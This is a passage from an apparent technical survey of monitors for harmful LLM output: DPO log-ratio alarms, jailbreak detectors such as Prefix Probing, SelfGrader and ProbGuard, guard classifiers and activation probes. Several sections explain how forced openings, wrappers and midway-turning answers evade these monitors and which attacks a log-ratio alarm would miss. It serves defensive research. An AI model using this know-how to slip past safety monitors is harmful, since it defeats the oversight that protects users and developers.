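Gao and colleagues attribute the low scores of the two older methods to a mismatch between training and use. Training constrains only the total score for a complete solution. If a three-step solution should score −6, step scores of −2, −2, −2 satisfy that constraint as well as 0, −6, 0 or +4, −5, −5, but only 0, −6, 0 singles out the middle step as the mistake. The scorer can therefore assign credit based on superficial features such as formatting.

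This is consistent with the identity above, which fixes every partial score only when the final scores of all possible continuations are known, and training covers only a handful of those continuations.

The training solutions also had tags for moves such as "assess" and "verify", which the ProcessBench solutions used for testing lacked. When solutions were in the training format, the older methods picked the best of several nearly as well as the new one did. Their weakness at finding errors is therefore partly another case of response shift.

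### Prefix-value learning

The repair is to train on every prefix, meaning every beginning of a solution. The method first averages the log-ratio over the t tokens written so far:

v(t) = (β / t) · (sum of the log-ratios of the first t tokens)

The loss at each prefix is −log σ( v(t) − m ) if the solution ended in a correct answer, and −log σ( −v(t) − m ) if it ended in a wrong one. The margin m pushes the values of v(t) for the two groups apart. Training still needs no step labels, because each prefix takes the label of the final answer.

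Each of these labels records whether one continuation from that point succeeded, so even correct early steps are marked wrong if the solution later fails. With labels from many solutions, the model can learn to estimate the chance of success from a given point. A monitor for unfinished answers needs the same kind of estimate, but for the chance that the finished answer will be harmful.

Prefix-value learning also outscored the implicit process reward model on larger models, though by less on the largest. With the step-only rule, it scored 38.3 against 30.0 on Llama-3.2-3B, and 45.6 against 42.2 on Qwen3-8B. Q-RM, an explicit token-level reward model, came close on both, at 37.7 and 45.3.

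Scoring only the current step worked better than using the running total, even for the new method, which trains on averages from the start of the solution. A running total includes all the earlier text, so a strong opening can hide a later mistake. Giving early prefixes more weight in training raised F1 on Qwen3-0.6B from 39.1 to 40.1, while favoring late ones lowered it to 37.2. Late weighting was better for choosing among finished solutions, so an operator who wants early warnings should not tune a scorer on complete responses.

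In another experiment, Gao and colleagues cut solutions at random points, tried five likely next tokens at each, and had the policy finish the solution once from each of the 2,500 resulting texts. The running score predicted whether the final answer would be correct with an AUROC of 0.64, but the change in score from the single new token had a correlation of only 0.02 with correctness. They expected the low correlation because one token rarely decides a long solution. Still, it means an alarm shouldn't act on one token's score.

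The method is less attractive as a ready-made monitor because it needs a separate scoring model and labelled outcomes. The settings in the experiments, β = 10 and m = 5, push the average log-ratio in wrong solutions below −0.5 per token, or below −100 in total for a 200-token solution. The earlier limit on low scores holds at every prefix, so the scoring model would almost never write such text itself and has to be separate from the model it monitors. Gao and colleagues also restrict their conclusions to tasks where a program can check the answer. To monitor for harm, the operator would have to collect labelled responses and run another round of training, as for any trained monitor of partial outputs.

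The scorer can also go out of date, because the probability of success from a prefix depends on which model continues it. Gao and colleagues kept updating a Llama-3.2-1B scorer on the changing policy's solutions without correcting for the balance of right and wrong answers. Its accuracy fell towards chance, and it became less useful to the policy than a scorer they had never updated.

### Where safety tuning changes a response

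Harmful answers have no agreed step labels, but researchers have measured where in such answers a tuned model differs from its base. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024), Qi, Panda and colleagues had a jailbroken GPT-3.5 Turbo answer 330 harmful requests. At each position in these answers, they computed the KL divergence between the next-token probabilities of a tuned model and its base. For both Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B, the divergence was much larger at the first few tokens than later.

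Those first tokens largely determine whether the model refuses or complies. The chat version of Llama 2 7B began 96.1% of its responses to the harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The base model, which has no safety tuning, gave harmful answers 68.6% of the time, but forcing it to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot" reduced the rate to 2.1%. Forcing the tuned models to begin with the opening tokens of a harmful answer raised their rate of harmful output from near zero to more than 50%.

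Qi and colleagues attribute the concentration in the early tokens to the training data and the way training uses them. People rarely write examples that begin to comply and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, a model that has learned to open with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening, so training almost never penalises what would follow. The theory of token scores also suggests that if the opening settles whether the model complies, even the optimal policy needs to change little after it. The concentration may therefore be partly a result of successful tuning, though it is inconvenient for a monitor.

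In *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) argue instead that training signals weaken along the response, leaving later positions undertrained. They counted base-favoured tokens, those the base model considers more probable than the tuned model does. Harmful contexts had about 45 at the earliest positions and 35 later, while ordinary contexts had about 30 and 25.

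A harmful answer might therefore contain more tokens with negative scores, which would help an alarm. But most of the frequent base-favoured tokens were punctuation, formatting and common words. Im and colleagues found the same kinds of token among the lowest scores in their Mistral model. An alarm that relied on these tokens would respond to an answer's layout, so a request for a different layout could change the result. Also, the base model came from the Llama 3.1 release and the tuned model from Llama 3, so some of the differences may not come from tuning.

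### The running score after an answer has complied

These measurements can be used to estimate how an answer's score changes once it has begun to comply. At each position, the KL divergence of the tuned model from the base is the average log-ratio of the next token when the tuned model writes it. For Llama 3.1 8B responding to harmful requests, Bach and colleagues found that this divergence fell from about 1.8 at the start of the response to about 0.5 later. So even late in a response, each token the tuned model writes adds about 0.5 to the score on average.

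Suppose an attacker forces a three-token opening with a total log-ratio of −8, and the tuned model then continues on its own at this rate.

| Tokens so far | Running total | Average per token |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −8.0 | −2.67 |
| 10 | −4.5 | −0.45 |
| 19 | 0.0 | 0.00 |
| 100 | +40.5 | +0.41 |

The next 16 tokens cancel the drop, and by token 100 the answer scores like any other text the tuned model has written. The rate of 0.5 may be too high for harmful continuations, because it also covers harmless text the model wrote. *Bleeding Pathways* found log-ratios near zero in the early part of toxic responses. At a rate of zero, the total would stay at −8, but the average per token would still rise to −0.08 by token 100.

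An alarm based on the lowest total so far would catch this attack at the third token if it scores the forced opening. If the system treats the opening as part of the prompt, scoring begins at the fourth token and the total never falls. A jailbreak that gets the model to write the opening itself is harder to catch, because the opening is no longer improbable given the prompt. When the tuned model samples its own text, the total ever reaches −8 in at most 0.03% of responses.

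The monitor works worst on answers that begin innocently and turn harmful halfway. By then the answer is well past the opening tokens, where a refusal would appear, and the tuned and base models give similar probabilities to the tokens that follow. A monitor that scored only the latest tokens, as the better rule on ProcessBench does, would have little signal of the harm.

Different safety training might help. Qi and colleagues trained a model on examples that start with harmful text and then switch to a refusal. This made the model diverge more from the base model later in harmful answers, and it made several kinds of attack less successful. The larger divergence should also give a running score more signal, but they did not test detection.

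### Choosing words by their log-ratio

The two models differ less on later tokens, but the differences can still be useful for steering. As Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote, Bach and colleagues penalised tokens that the base model favoured, in proportion to how much more the base model favoured them. This is nearly the same calculation as Goodfire's amplification. The penalty reduced the success rate of attacks that forced the first four tokens of a harmful answer from 47.5% to 0.2%. Most scores on general ability tests changed by less than two points.

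*Alignment-Aware Decoding* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues, 2026) goes further and chooses every token by its log-ratio. At each position, the method picks the token whose probability grew by the largest factor from the model before DPO to the DPO-tuned model. Used alone, this rule produces broken text. A word that grammar requires is probable under both models, so its ratio is close to 1 and the rule picks a stranger word with a higher ratio. Ratios are also unreliable for improbable tokens, because DPO trains on too little data to fit them well. If a token's probability rises from 0.000001 to 0.0001, its ratio is 100, while a sensible word that goes from 0.3 to 0.6 has a ratio of only 2.

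To fix this, the method considers only tokens at least a tenth as probable as the tuned model's top choice. If the top choice is the sensible word at 0.6, the cut-off is 0.06, which excludes the stray token. Performance was best with cut-offs between a tenth and a fifth of the top choice's probability.

Answers written this way were better by several measures. GPT-4 Turbo preferred them to the ordinary answers of a DPO-tuned 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model in 71.5% of comparisons. In a small study with a Llama model, 40 human raters preferred them in 58.7% of comparisons. Using an unrelated smaller model as the reference worked much worse, which fits the RewardBench result on mismatched references.

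The gains were less consistent on the dataset closest to safety, Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dialogues. Berdoz and colleagues scored answers with a reward model trained on the same dataset. In their main experiments, the new method beat ordinary DPO output in 60% to 63% of comparisons. When they trained all the model's weights instead of a small add-on, it won 64% of comparisons for a 1-billion-parameter Llama and 54% for a 3-billion-parameter one. It also lost about two thirds of comparisons with a rival method that combines the ratio with the reference model's probabilities. Results were mixed for models tuned by reinforcement learning.

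This is evidence that token log-ratios carry useful information about text the model is writing. But choosing a word is easier than raising an alarm, because the candidate words all follow the same text, so its value cancels when they are compared.

In the experiments, running a reference model in step with generation slowed decoding to about half its ordinary speed when both models shared one GPU, and to about three quarters when they ran on separate GPUs.

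A monitor could use the same filter and ignore any written token that falls below the cut-off. For an alarm on low scores, this would remove most of the signal along with the noise. If the top choice has a probability of 0.5, the filter keeps only tokens with a probability of at least 0.05, and no such token can have a log-ratio below −3.0. The filter is also likely to discard the first token of a harmful answer. When the tuned model gives a refusal a probability of 0.95 and compliance 0.001, the filter discards the compliant token, which carries most of the evidence that the model has complied.

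Berdoz and colleagues also tried searching over several continuations at once, which worked better when they ignored the log-ratio wherever the next token was highly predictable. A monitor with that rule would skip many of the full stops and line breaks that cause outliers, but it would also skip the opening of a refusal. The filter is better suited to alarms on high scores, such as those for planted behaviour, because it easily passes a sentence that fine-tuning has made probable but blocks a stray token with a large ratio and a tiny probability.

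## Detecting jailbreaks from the model's own signals

A jailbreak is a prompt written to get a model to produce content that its developers trained it to refuse. It works by changing the model's probabilities. The implicit reward depends on those same probabilities, so a successful attack may also keep the monitor from detecting it.

Detecting a harmful request is a different task from detecting that the model complied with it. A request for poison instructions is harmful even if the model refuses, but the user gets the instructions only if it complies. Most published detectors are tested on detecting harmful requests, but an output monitor has to detect compliance.

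### Harmful requests and successful attacks

*Measuring the Wrong Thing* (Luo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether scores that recognise harmful requests also identify the attacks that succeed. The study took 100 harmful and 100 harmless goals from JailbreakBench, a public test set, and presented each plainly and inside one of five wrappers, such as a role-play or a claim of special authority. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered all 400 prompts, and the guard classifier Llama Guard 3 judged the answers. Wrapping raised the share of harmful goals that got a harmful answer from 5% to 27%.

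Their main score uses attention, which a language model uses to draw on earlier tokens. They inserted three learned vectors near the start of the input and measured the attention from the prompt's last token to those vectors. A classifier trained on 2,000 prompts labelled safe or harmful turned these measurements into a harmfulness score. The model wrote its answers without the inserted vectors.

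The comparison included five baselines: rare tokens instead of learned vectors, attention at the same place with nothing inserted, attention to the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the model's preference for refusing words over agreeing ones, and Llama Guard's classification of the prompts. The table gives AUROCs. In the last column, a value below 0.5 means that successful attacks tended to look less harmful than failed ones.

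| Score | Harmful or harmless, plain | Harmful or harmless, wrapped | Successful or failed, wrapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned vectors | 0.936 | 0.803 | 0.220 |
| Rare tokens | 0.961 | 0.760 | 0.195 |
| Nothing inserted | 0.945 | 0.751 | 0.149 |
| Attention to system prompt | 0.956 | 0.828 | 0.145 |
| Refusing and agreeing words | 0.894 | 0.782 | 0.248 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.875 | 0.840 | 0.507 |

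All five internal scores detected harmful requests fairly well, but they ranked successful and failed attacks in the wrong order. Llama Guard, a separate model, did not reverse the order, but it couldn't distinguish successful attacks from failed ones either.

A filter built on the main score would therefore mostly block attacks that were going to fail. With a threshold meant to flag 5% of harmless prompts, it blocked 31 of the 73 failed attacks and 4 of the 27 successful ones. At 10%, it blocked 59 failed attacks and 8 successful ones. It still stopped about 2.6 times as many successful attacks as random blocking with the same false positive rate. Luo and colleagues attribute only about a quarter of the misses at the 5% setting to the reversed order. The filter would have missed about half of those attacks even without a wrapper.

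The AUROC of 0.220 is imprecise because it rests on only 27 successes, and its 95% interval is 0.109 to 0.343. A second judge, Qwen3-14B, classified only 14 of the 27 as successes, but the AUROC was again 0.220. The researchers also tested seven stronger attack methods on Llama. With Llama Guard as judge, the AUROCs ranged from 0.19 to 0.49.

The result varied more between models. Rebuilding the score for each model gave an AUROC of 0.078 for Qwen2.5-7B, which had only 10 successes, and 0.470 for Mistral-7B. Mistral had already complied with 68% of the plain harmful requests, and wrapping raised this only to 70%, so the attack had little effect to detect.

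### Why successful attacks can look harmless

Luo and colleagues hypothesize that a wrapper weakens the internal features used to compute a harmfulness score, while separately changing the processes that determine whether the model complies. Their controls rule out some simpler causes, since the reversal remained when they inserted nothing and when they corrected for longer prompts drawing attention away from the measured positions.

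A selection effect may also contribute. If a model refuses the requests it recognises as harmful, the attacks that succeed will be the ones it recognised least. The plain harmful prompts are consistent with this, with an AUROC of 0.128, though only five of them succeeded. Some of these goals may have been milder. But higher scores still went with fewer successes after the researchers controlled for the score and outcome of the plain version and for the type of wrapper.

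Recognising harm doesn't depend on being able to refuse. *The Geometry of Harmful Intent* (2026) compared a small Qwen3.5 chat model with a version whose ability to refuse had been removed. It used internal activations to separate harmful from ordinary prompts, with an AUROC of 0.950 for the chat model and 0.952 for the altered version. A model can therefore answer a harmful request even when its activations clearly distinguish that request from an ordinary one.

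The model's internal state also contains information about whether an attack will succeed before the model starts writing. Luo and colleagues trained a classifier on attack outcomes using the same internal measurements, and it separated successes from failures with an AUROC of 0.930. This fell to 0.875 on a type of wrapper left out of training and to 0.725 on a separate set of jailbreak prompts. Part of the 0.930 comes from recognising the wrapper, since a baseline using only each wrapper's success rate reached about 0.77. The main fault of the original scores was their training labels, which described the request rather than the outcome.

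The implicit reward scores the answer, so these results don't apply to it directly, but the earlier limit on low scores gives it a similar weakness. Suppose the reference model complies with a harmful request 80% of the time under either of two attacks, while the tuned model complies 90% of the time under the first and 1% under the second. If we treat compliance as a single response, its log-ratio is log(0.9/0.8) = 0.12 under the first attack and log(0.01/0.8) = −4.4 under the second. An alarm that triggers below −3 would catch every success of the second attack but none of the first, which succeeds far more often.

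### Comparing refusing and agreeing openings

Other detectors that use output probabilities report much better results, partly because they ask a different question. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Prefix Probing*, compare how probable the model finds two kinds of opening:

score = average log-probability of refusing openings − average log-probability of agreeing openings

The averages are per token, and the detector flags the prompt if the score exceeds a threshold. The model scores a few fixed phrases after the prompt without generating any text. This reuses its computation from reading the prompt and takes 3 to 15 milliseconds. *Single-pass Detection of Jailbreaking Input in Large Language Models* (2025) earlier used the probabilities of the first few output tokens in a similar way.

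Yang and colleagues tested eight models on five datasets of harmful and harmless prompts. They measured F1, which is high only if a detector catches most harmful prompts and most of its flags are correct. The models' average F1 ranged from 78.6 for Qwen3-32B to 86.1 for Qwen2.5-72B, and the best dedicated guard classifiers averaged 85.6. On WildGuardTest, the dataset aimed at jailbreaks, the three models compared with the guards scored 81 to 82, and the best guard scored 89.7.

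Detection depends heavily on the choice of openings. With handwritten phrases, the AUROC was 0.685 for Llama 3.1 8B and only 0.299, well below chance, for Qwen3-8B. An automatic search for phrases that separated a few dozen labelled prompts raised these to 0.871 and 0.840. Prefix Probing doesn't need a reference model, but it does need labelled examples for this search, although far fewer than a trained classifier needs.

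These tests measure whether the detector recognises harmful prompts, not whether it detects compliance. Suppose a plain harmful request gives the refusing opening an average log-probability of −1 per token and the agreeing opening −3. The score is the difference, 2, so the detector flags the request. If a jailbreak swaps the two values, the score becomes −2 and the request passes. A more effective jailbreak therefore makes the prompt look more harmless to the detector. Luo and colleagues tested a word-preference score closely related to Prefix Probing, and its AUROC for jailbreak success was 0.248. Unlike Prefix Probing, their method fed word scores from every layer of the model into a trained classifier.

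An operator with a DPO model could take the log-probability of a refusing opening minus that of an agreeing one under the tuned model, then subtract the same difference under the reference model. This would give the difference between the two openings' log-ratios, and the part of the implicit reward that depends only on the prompt would cancel. A successful jailbreak would still push the result in the wrong direction by making the tuned model more likely to agree.

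### Asking the model to grade the request

A jailbreak changes how a model responds to a request, but it may not change the model's judgement when asked about the request. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SelfGrader*, put the user's message inside a grading task. One prompt asks the model to rate how malicious the message is from 0 to 100, and another asks how benign it is. Instead of taking the number the model would write, SelfGrader averages the numbers, weighted by their probabilities. If M is the average for maliciousness and B the average for benignness, then

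score = ½ M + ½ (100 − B)

A message with M = 80 and B = 10 scores 85. SelfGrader blocks anything above 50. To make the average more stable, it keeps only the 20 most probable numbers in each rating.

Zhang and colleagues tested SelfGrader on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with six kinds of attack. Without a defence, 10.0% of attempts succeeded on average. With SelfGrader, 2.5% got past the filter and 0.11% succeeded. The filter wrongly blocked 1.9% of harmless prompts, which is good for this kind of research but nearly 40 times the rate at which Anthropic's newer safeguard flags traffic. The check took 0.77 seconds, almost as long as the 0.86 seconds the model took to answer.

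Both ratings were necessary. Using only the maliciousness rating raised the false positive rate to 29%, and using only the benignness rating let 48% of attacks through. Removing the scored examples from the prompts had an even larger effect, letting 70% of attacks through.

The figures also allow a rough check for the reversal that Luo and colleagues found. Only MultiJail, a set of harmful requests in several languages, had enough attempts get past the filter for this check. SelfGrader let through 11.8% of all attempts and 14% of those that would have succeeded without it. This doesn't suggest a strong reversal, but the second figure is based on few attempts. SelfGrader avoids the problem mainly by blocking nearly every attack, whether or not it would have worked.

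SelfGrader has a written description of harm, which the implicit reward lacks. Its scored examples define the policy the model applies, and an operator can change them without retraining. The implicit reward contains only the preferences the labellers expressed. Asking a model for a verdict was also more robust to rewording than the implicit reward in tests by Razin and colleagues.

### Predicting compliance from the first tokens

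Huang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *ProbGuard*, target compliance itself. Their guard estimates the chance that the model's current answer will end up harmful:

risk after k tokens = P( finished answer is harmful | prompt and first k tokens )

Each training target starts from an answer stopped after 5 to 15 tokens. The model finishes the answer 16 times, and a separate judge model labels the endings. The target is the share labeled harmful, so 12 harmful endings out of 16 give 0.75. The guard, an 8-billion-parameter model by default, learns to predict this share from the prompt and the 50 most probable tokens at each step so far, with their probabilities.

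After ten tokens, ProbGuard's estimates were close to the targets. Their Brier score (the average squared error) ranged from 0.004 to 0.069 across three models and three datasets. For Qwen3-8B on one dataset it was 0.014, while the best of 13 other methods scored 0.115. The comparison favours ProbGuard because most of the other methods were built to label text as safe or unsafe rather than to predict this share.

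Huang and colleagues then tried six jailbreak methods on Qwen3-8B. The table shows how often attacks succeeded when each guard could stop the answer after ten tokens.

| Test set | No defence | Llama Guard 3 | ProbGuard, 0.6 billion parameters | ProbGuard, 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 53.8% | 3.7% | 2.8% | 0.8% |
| HarmBench | 37.8% | 1.2% | 2.8% | 0.7% |

The larger guard stopped about 98% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. But every prompt in this test was harmful, so a guard that stopped every answer would have scored higher. The main results don't include a false positive rate on ordinary harmless requests, which an operator would need before using the guard. The Brier scores are better evidence than the 98% figure that ProbGuard separates answers that will become harmful from those that won't.

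The probabilities contributed little. On Qwen3-8B, a version of the guard that received only the chosen tokens had a Brier score of 0.016, compared with 0.014 for the full version. The gap was wider for Llama. Most of ProbGuard's advantage therefore seems to come from training on outcomes, which is consistent with the results of the classifier that Luo and colleagues trained on attack success.

The implicit reward's running total forecasts only its own final value. ProbGuard forecasts harm directly, using a plain average over the deployed model's own continuations. This requires a judge, many sampled continuations and a new training run, none of which the implicit reward needs.

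### The nearest tests of the log-ratio

No one appears to have published a test of a DPO model's log-ratio as an alarm on jailbroken answers yet. The closest is a small experiment by Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024) in *Emulated Disalignment*, a paper mainly about an attack on openly released models. They computed the log-ratio between a safety-tuned model and the model before safety tuning for four families, Llama 1, Llama 2, Mistral and Alpaca. They took harmful requests from Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data and, for each one, scored the response that labellers preferred, the response that labellers rejected, and a rejected response to a different request.

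In all four families, the preferred responses tended to score higher than the rejected ones. Zhou and colleagues plotted the lowest 15% of scores, where an alarm's threshold would sit. The result is encouraging because the harmful responses still score lower when scores from many prompts are pooled.

The experiment falls well short of testing a monitor, though. The paper shows the distributions but reports no AUROC or detection rate. The responses came from an existing dataset rather than from the models themselves, so the limit on how low a model's own text can score didn't apply. The experiment included no jailbreaks and no harmless requests for measuring false alarms, and the paper doesn't identify any of the tuned models as DPO-trained.

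Xie and colleagues found that in backdoored models, the log-ratio nearly always favoured the harmful response when the trigger was present. This is the closest evidence about successful attacks, but an ordinary jailbreak might affect the log-ratio less because it doesn't change the model's training.

Explicit reward models can fail on jailbreaks too. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) gives an example in which a reward model trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness scored a jailbroken answer higher than a safe one. A single score can let helpfulness outweigh harm, so the paper proposes predicting a range of possible rewards for each answer and judging the answer by the low end. *Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (2024) tested reward models on more such pairs of answers to jailbreak prompts. A DPO log-ratio could be used to score the same pairs.

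Two recent methods resemble the missing test only in their formulas. *TLRS-DPO* (2026) has a "risk scoring" scheme that splits the implicit reward into token scores, but uses it to improve training. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) detects harm with a difference of log-probabilities, comparing how well the labels "unsafe" and "safe" explain a response. However, its model has learned what those labels mean, while a DPO model and its reference have not.

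### The missing experiment

A direct test would start with a DPO-tuned model whose training data include harmlessness labels, along with the exact reference model used in that training. Comparing the implicit reward with an explicit reward model trained on the same pairs would show whether any failure comes from the implicit reward or from the data.

The prompts could follow Luo and colleagues' design, with harmful and harmless goals in both plain and wrapped form. Wrapping the harmless goals too stops a monitor from succeeding just by recognising wrappers. The DPO model should generate the answers itself, at the temperature used to compute the ratio. Judges should then label each answer by whether it gives real help with the harmful goal, and people should check a sample of the labels, given how much the automatic judges disagreed about success.

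The researchers would then score every answer by its total log-ratio, its average log-ratio per token, its lowest running total, and its log-ratio minus that of a stock refusal. They should also score each answer to a wrapped request as if it were a reply to the plain request, because this is the most likely way to catch a successful jailbreak. The result would be an upper limit on how well a deployed monitor could do, since that monitor would have to extract the plain request from the attack.

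The researchers should set each threshold on one set of harmless conversations and check it on a second set large enough to confirm a low false positive rate. If attacks succeeded 27% of the time, as in the Llama test, about 1,100 attempts would produce 300 harmful answers, enough to measure a detection rate of 50% to within about 6 percentage points. They should report the detection rate separately for attacks that seldom work and attacks that usually do because, based on the arithmetic above, the alarm is likely to catch the first kind and miss the second.

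## Separately trained guard classifiers and probes

Developers who want to catch harmful answers normally train a monitor for that purpose, such as a guard classifier or a probe. A guard classifier is a separate model that judges whether a prompt or response is harmful. A probe is a very small classifier, often just a weighted sum, that uses the internal activations the deployed model already computes. Both need labelled examples of harm, and developers who use the implicit reward instead hope to avoid that requirement.

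Each training example is a single text labelled safe or unsafe, and the usual loss is −log P(correct label). A constant added to the score of every answer to a prompt cancels out of a loss on preference pairs but not out of this one, so training penalises a monitor that rates a dull answer to one prompt as riskier than a harmful answer to another. In the earlier two-prompt example, a guard would be trained to label one of the four answers unsafe and the other three safe, so one threshold could work for both prompts.

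### How developers train guard classifiers

Language models now do much of the labelling. For *DT-Guard*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) collected 1.9 million examples from existing safety datasets and had the language model GLM-5.1 label each one again. They kept an example if the new label matched the original. Otherwise, GLM-5.1 labelled it three more times. If all three attempts agreed on a new label, experts checked it. If the attempts disagreed, the example was labelled "borderline". After filtering and balancing, 811,897 examples remained.

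Their guard has 4 billion parameters. It first learned to name the user's intent, the type of risk and the verdict, with written reasoning for some examples. The researchers then had it judge each training example three times. They used the examples it always got wrong for another round of supervised training. They used DPO on those it got right only some of the time, with the correct verdicts as preferred responses and the wrong ones as rejected responses. In use, the guard outputs only its labels, without reasoning.

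The extra stages raised average F1 slightly across seven response benchmarks, from 84.7 for a version trained on plain labels to 86.3 before the DPO stage and 87.0 after it. Training on written reasoning for every example lowered F1 to 82.4, because the guard had learned to rely on reasoning that it doesn't write when deployed.

LLaDA-Guard, the model in *Safety Reconstructed*, is a closer relative of the implicit reward because its score is also a difference between two log-probabilities:

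score = log P(response | prompt, "unsafe") − log P(response | prompt, "safe")

A single 8-billion-parameter model supplies both terms. It learned from 40,000 labelled examples to fill in hidden words of a text, given the text's label. Training pushed the score above zero for unsafe texts and below zero for safe ones, so zero is a natural threshold. A DPO model's log-ratio has no such threshold. To estimate the two terms, the guard hides 15% of the tokens in three different ways under each label, which takes six scoring passes. Similarly, in the spam experiments, the log-ratio worked best when one of its two models had learned from bad examples.

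*GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026) presents a much smaller guard, with 0.3 billion parameters. It takes the text and a list of possible labels as input and scores all the labels in one pass, while most guards generate their verdict token by token.

### Results on finished responses

Scores from different papers are not comparable, even on benchmarks with the same name. On SafeRLHF responses, Qwen3Guard-8B, a guard from the Qwen developers, has an F1 of 82.0 in *DT-Guard*, 89.7 in *Safety Reconstructed* and 70.5 in *GLiGuard*. The papers may have used different test examples or counted Qwen3Guard's middle verdict, "controversial", differently. The table therefore compares each new guard with Qwen3Guard-8B on the same benchmarks in the same paper.

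| Guard | Parameters | Response benchmarks | Average F1 | Qwen3Guard-8B, average F1 | F1 on XSTest responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DT-Guard | 4 billion | 7 | 87.0 | 86.3 | 91.7 |
| LLaDA-Guard | 8 billion | 3 | 89.3 | 89.5 | 92.8 |
| GLiGuard | 0.3 billion | 4 | 82.7 | 84.1 | 74.3 |

On average, the guards all perform fairly close to Qwen3Guard-8B. GLiGuard is the most interesting for an operator worried about cost, since it took 26 milliseconds on short texts, against 426 for Qwen3Guard-8B. Computing the implicit reward of a 70-billion-parameter model would require a reference model more than 200 times the size of GLiGuard.

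GLiGuard struggles with harmless text that sounds dangerous. Qwen3Guard-8B scored 92.1 on XSTest responses in all three papers, nearly 18 points above GLiGuard. Zaratiana and colleagues list sensitivity to harmless trigger words as an unsolved problem. But more parameters don't guarantee better results, since the 27-billion-parameter ShieldGemma averaged only 66.5 on the same four benchmarks.

*Safety Reconstructed* measures over-flagging with PHTest, a set of harmless prompts such as "how to kill a mosquito". LLaDA-Guard flagged 12% of them, Qwen3Guard-8B 20% and WildGuard 23%. Llama Guard 3 flagged only 5%, but its average F1 on the paper's other benchmarks was 78.1, against 84.9 for LLaDA-Guard. PHTest's prompts were chosen to cause false alarms, so these rates would be lower in ordinary traffic.

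A guard's score can also be an estimate of the probability of harm. The calibration error of such estimates is the average gap between a guard's confidence and its accuracy. *Safety Reconstructed* reports an error of 8.8 percentage points for LLaDA-Guard and 13.8 for Qwen3Guard. An operator would need labelled examples to convert a DPO model's log-ratio into an estimate of the probability of harm.

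*When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) reports a lower calibration error of 4.3 points for the 2-billion-parameter ResponseGuard, though on different benchmarks. Rescaling its scores by a single number reduced the error to 1.5 points. ResponseGuard, which judges text and images in one pass, had an F1 of 77.3 on harmful responses and took 68 milliseconds. A 3-billion-parameter guard that writes out its reasoning first had an F1 of 76.6 and took 10 seconds. The reasoning guard gave 99.8% of texts a score of almost exactly 0 or 1, which made it hard to choose a strict threshold. At a false positive rate of 1%, it kept only about a tenth of its detection rate.

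A guard with a good F1 can still have a false positive rate that is far too high for live use. Suppose half the responses in a benchmark are harmful, and a guard catches 87% of them with 87% of its flags correct. It then flags 13% of the harmless responses. If one in 1,000 responses in real traffic were harmful, fewer than 1% of this guard's flags would be correct. Guards with high benchmark scores therefore still need a stricter threshold or a second check to approach the 0.05% flag rate of Anthropic's newer safeguard.

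### Probes on the deployed model's activations

A guard classifier has to reprocess text that the deployed model has already processed. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, Anthropic, 2025) reused the deployed model's representations to detect requests for help with biological weapons. The deployed model was the largest of a family of Claude 3 Sonnet models, and the smaller ones served as ordinary guard classifiers for comparison.

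They tested three kinds of probe. The mean-token probe averages the activations over the whole prompt and then takes a weighted sum. The suffix probe adds a question at the end of the prompt, asking whether the text contains harmful biological information, and uses the activations at the last token. The third gives every token t its own score s(t) between 0 and 1 and keeps a moving average:

m(t) = ½ s(t) + ½ m(t − 1)

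The final score is the highest value that m reaches. Ten consecutive tokens with a score of 1 push m above 0.99 wherever they occur. In a 1,000-token prompt whose other tokens score 0, the same ten tokens would give an ordinary average of only 0.01. Averaging a DPO model's per-token log-ratios dilutes short harmful passages in the same way.

A fourth monitor copied the deployed model's last layer and retrained the copy to classify prompts, leaving the original model unchanged.

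All the monitors were trained on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them harmful. Claude 3.5 models wrote these prompts from a description of permitted and restricted content. About 4,000 of the harmful test prompts were dangerous questions disguised with methods such as ciphers and jailbreak templates, including some methods absent from the training data. The other 2,500 came from people who had attacked a different Claude model and obtained a harmful answer.

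The performance measure is an AUROC that covers only false positive rates from 0.1% to 10%, on a logarithmic scale, so the range from 0.1% to 1% counts as much as the range from 1% to 10%. The table compares each monitor with the ordinary classifiers on this measure. Compute figures are percentages of the deployed model's computation, and they are illustrative because Anthropic keeps the architecture secret.

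| Monitor | Added computation | Detection performance |
|---|---|---|
| Mean-token probe | 0.1% | Below a classifier costing 0.6% |
| Moving-average probe | 0.1% | Between classifiers costing 2% and 9% |
| Suffix probe | 3% | About the same as the moving-average probe |
| One retrained layer | 4.25% | Slightly above a classifier costing 25% |

Retraining more layers gave no clear improvement. The retrained layer did worse than a full classifier on new examples similar to the training data, but equally well on the harder test set. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that starting from a larger model helps a monitor generalise to unfamiliar text.

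A monitor that uses little compute can also decide which prompts a stronger one should check. Suppose a probe uses 0.1% as much compute as the deployed model and passes 5% of harmless prompts to a classifier as large as that model. Monitoring a harmless prompt then takes an average of 0.1% + 5% × 100%, or 5.1%, of the deployed model's compute. With the moving-average probe or the retrained layer as the first stage, the combination used less than a tenth of the compute of the large classifier alone, without a significant loss of performance. It sometimes did slightly better than the large classifier alone, because the two monitors made different mistakes.

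The study is good evidence that a probe can handle unfamiliar disguises, but its monitors examined only prompts, so they couldn't detect whether the model complied, and its attackers knew nothing about the monitors. A probe may be easier to fool than a separate classifier, because an attack that changes the deployed model's activations also changes the probe's input.

Luo and colleagues found that internal scores rated successful jailbreaks as less harmful than failed ones, which may seem to conflict with this result. One difference is that the training data here included disguised requests. In addition, all 2,500 human attacks had succeeded, but against another model, and the reported performance combines them with the other test prompts.

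### A probe at the assistant header

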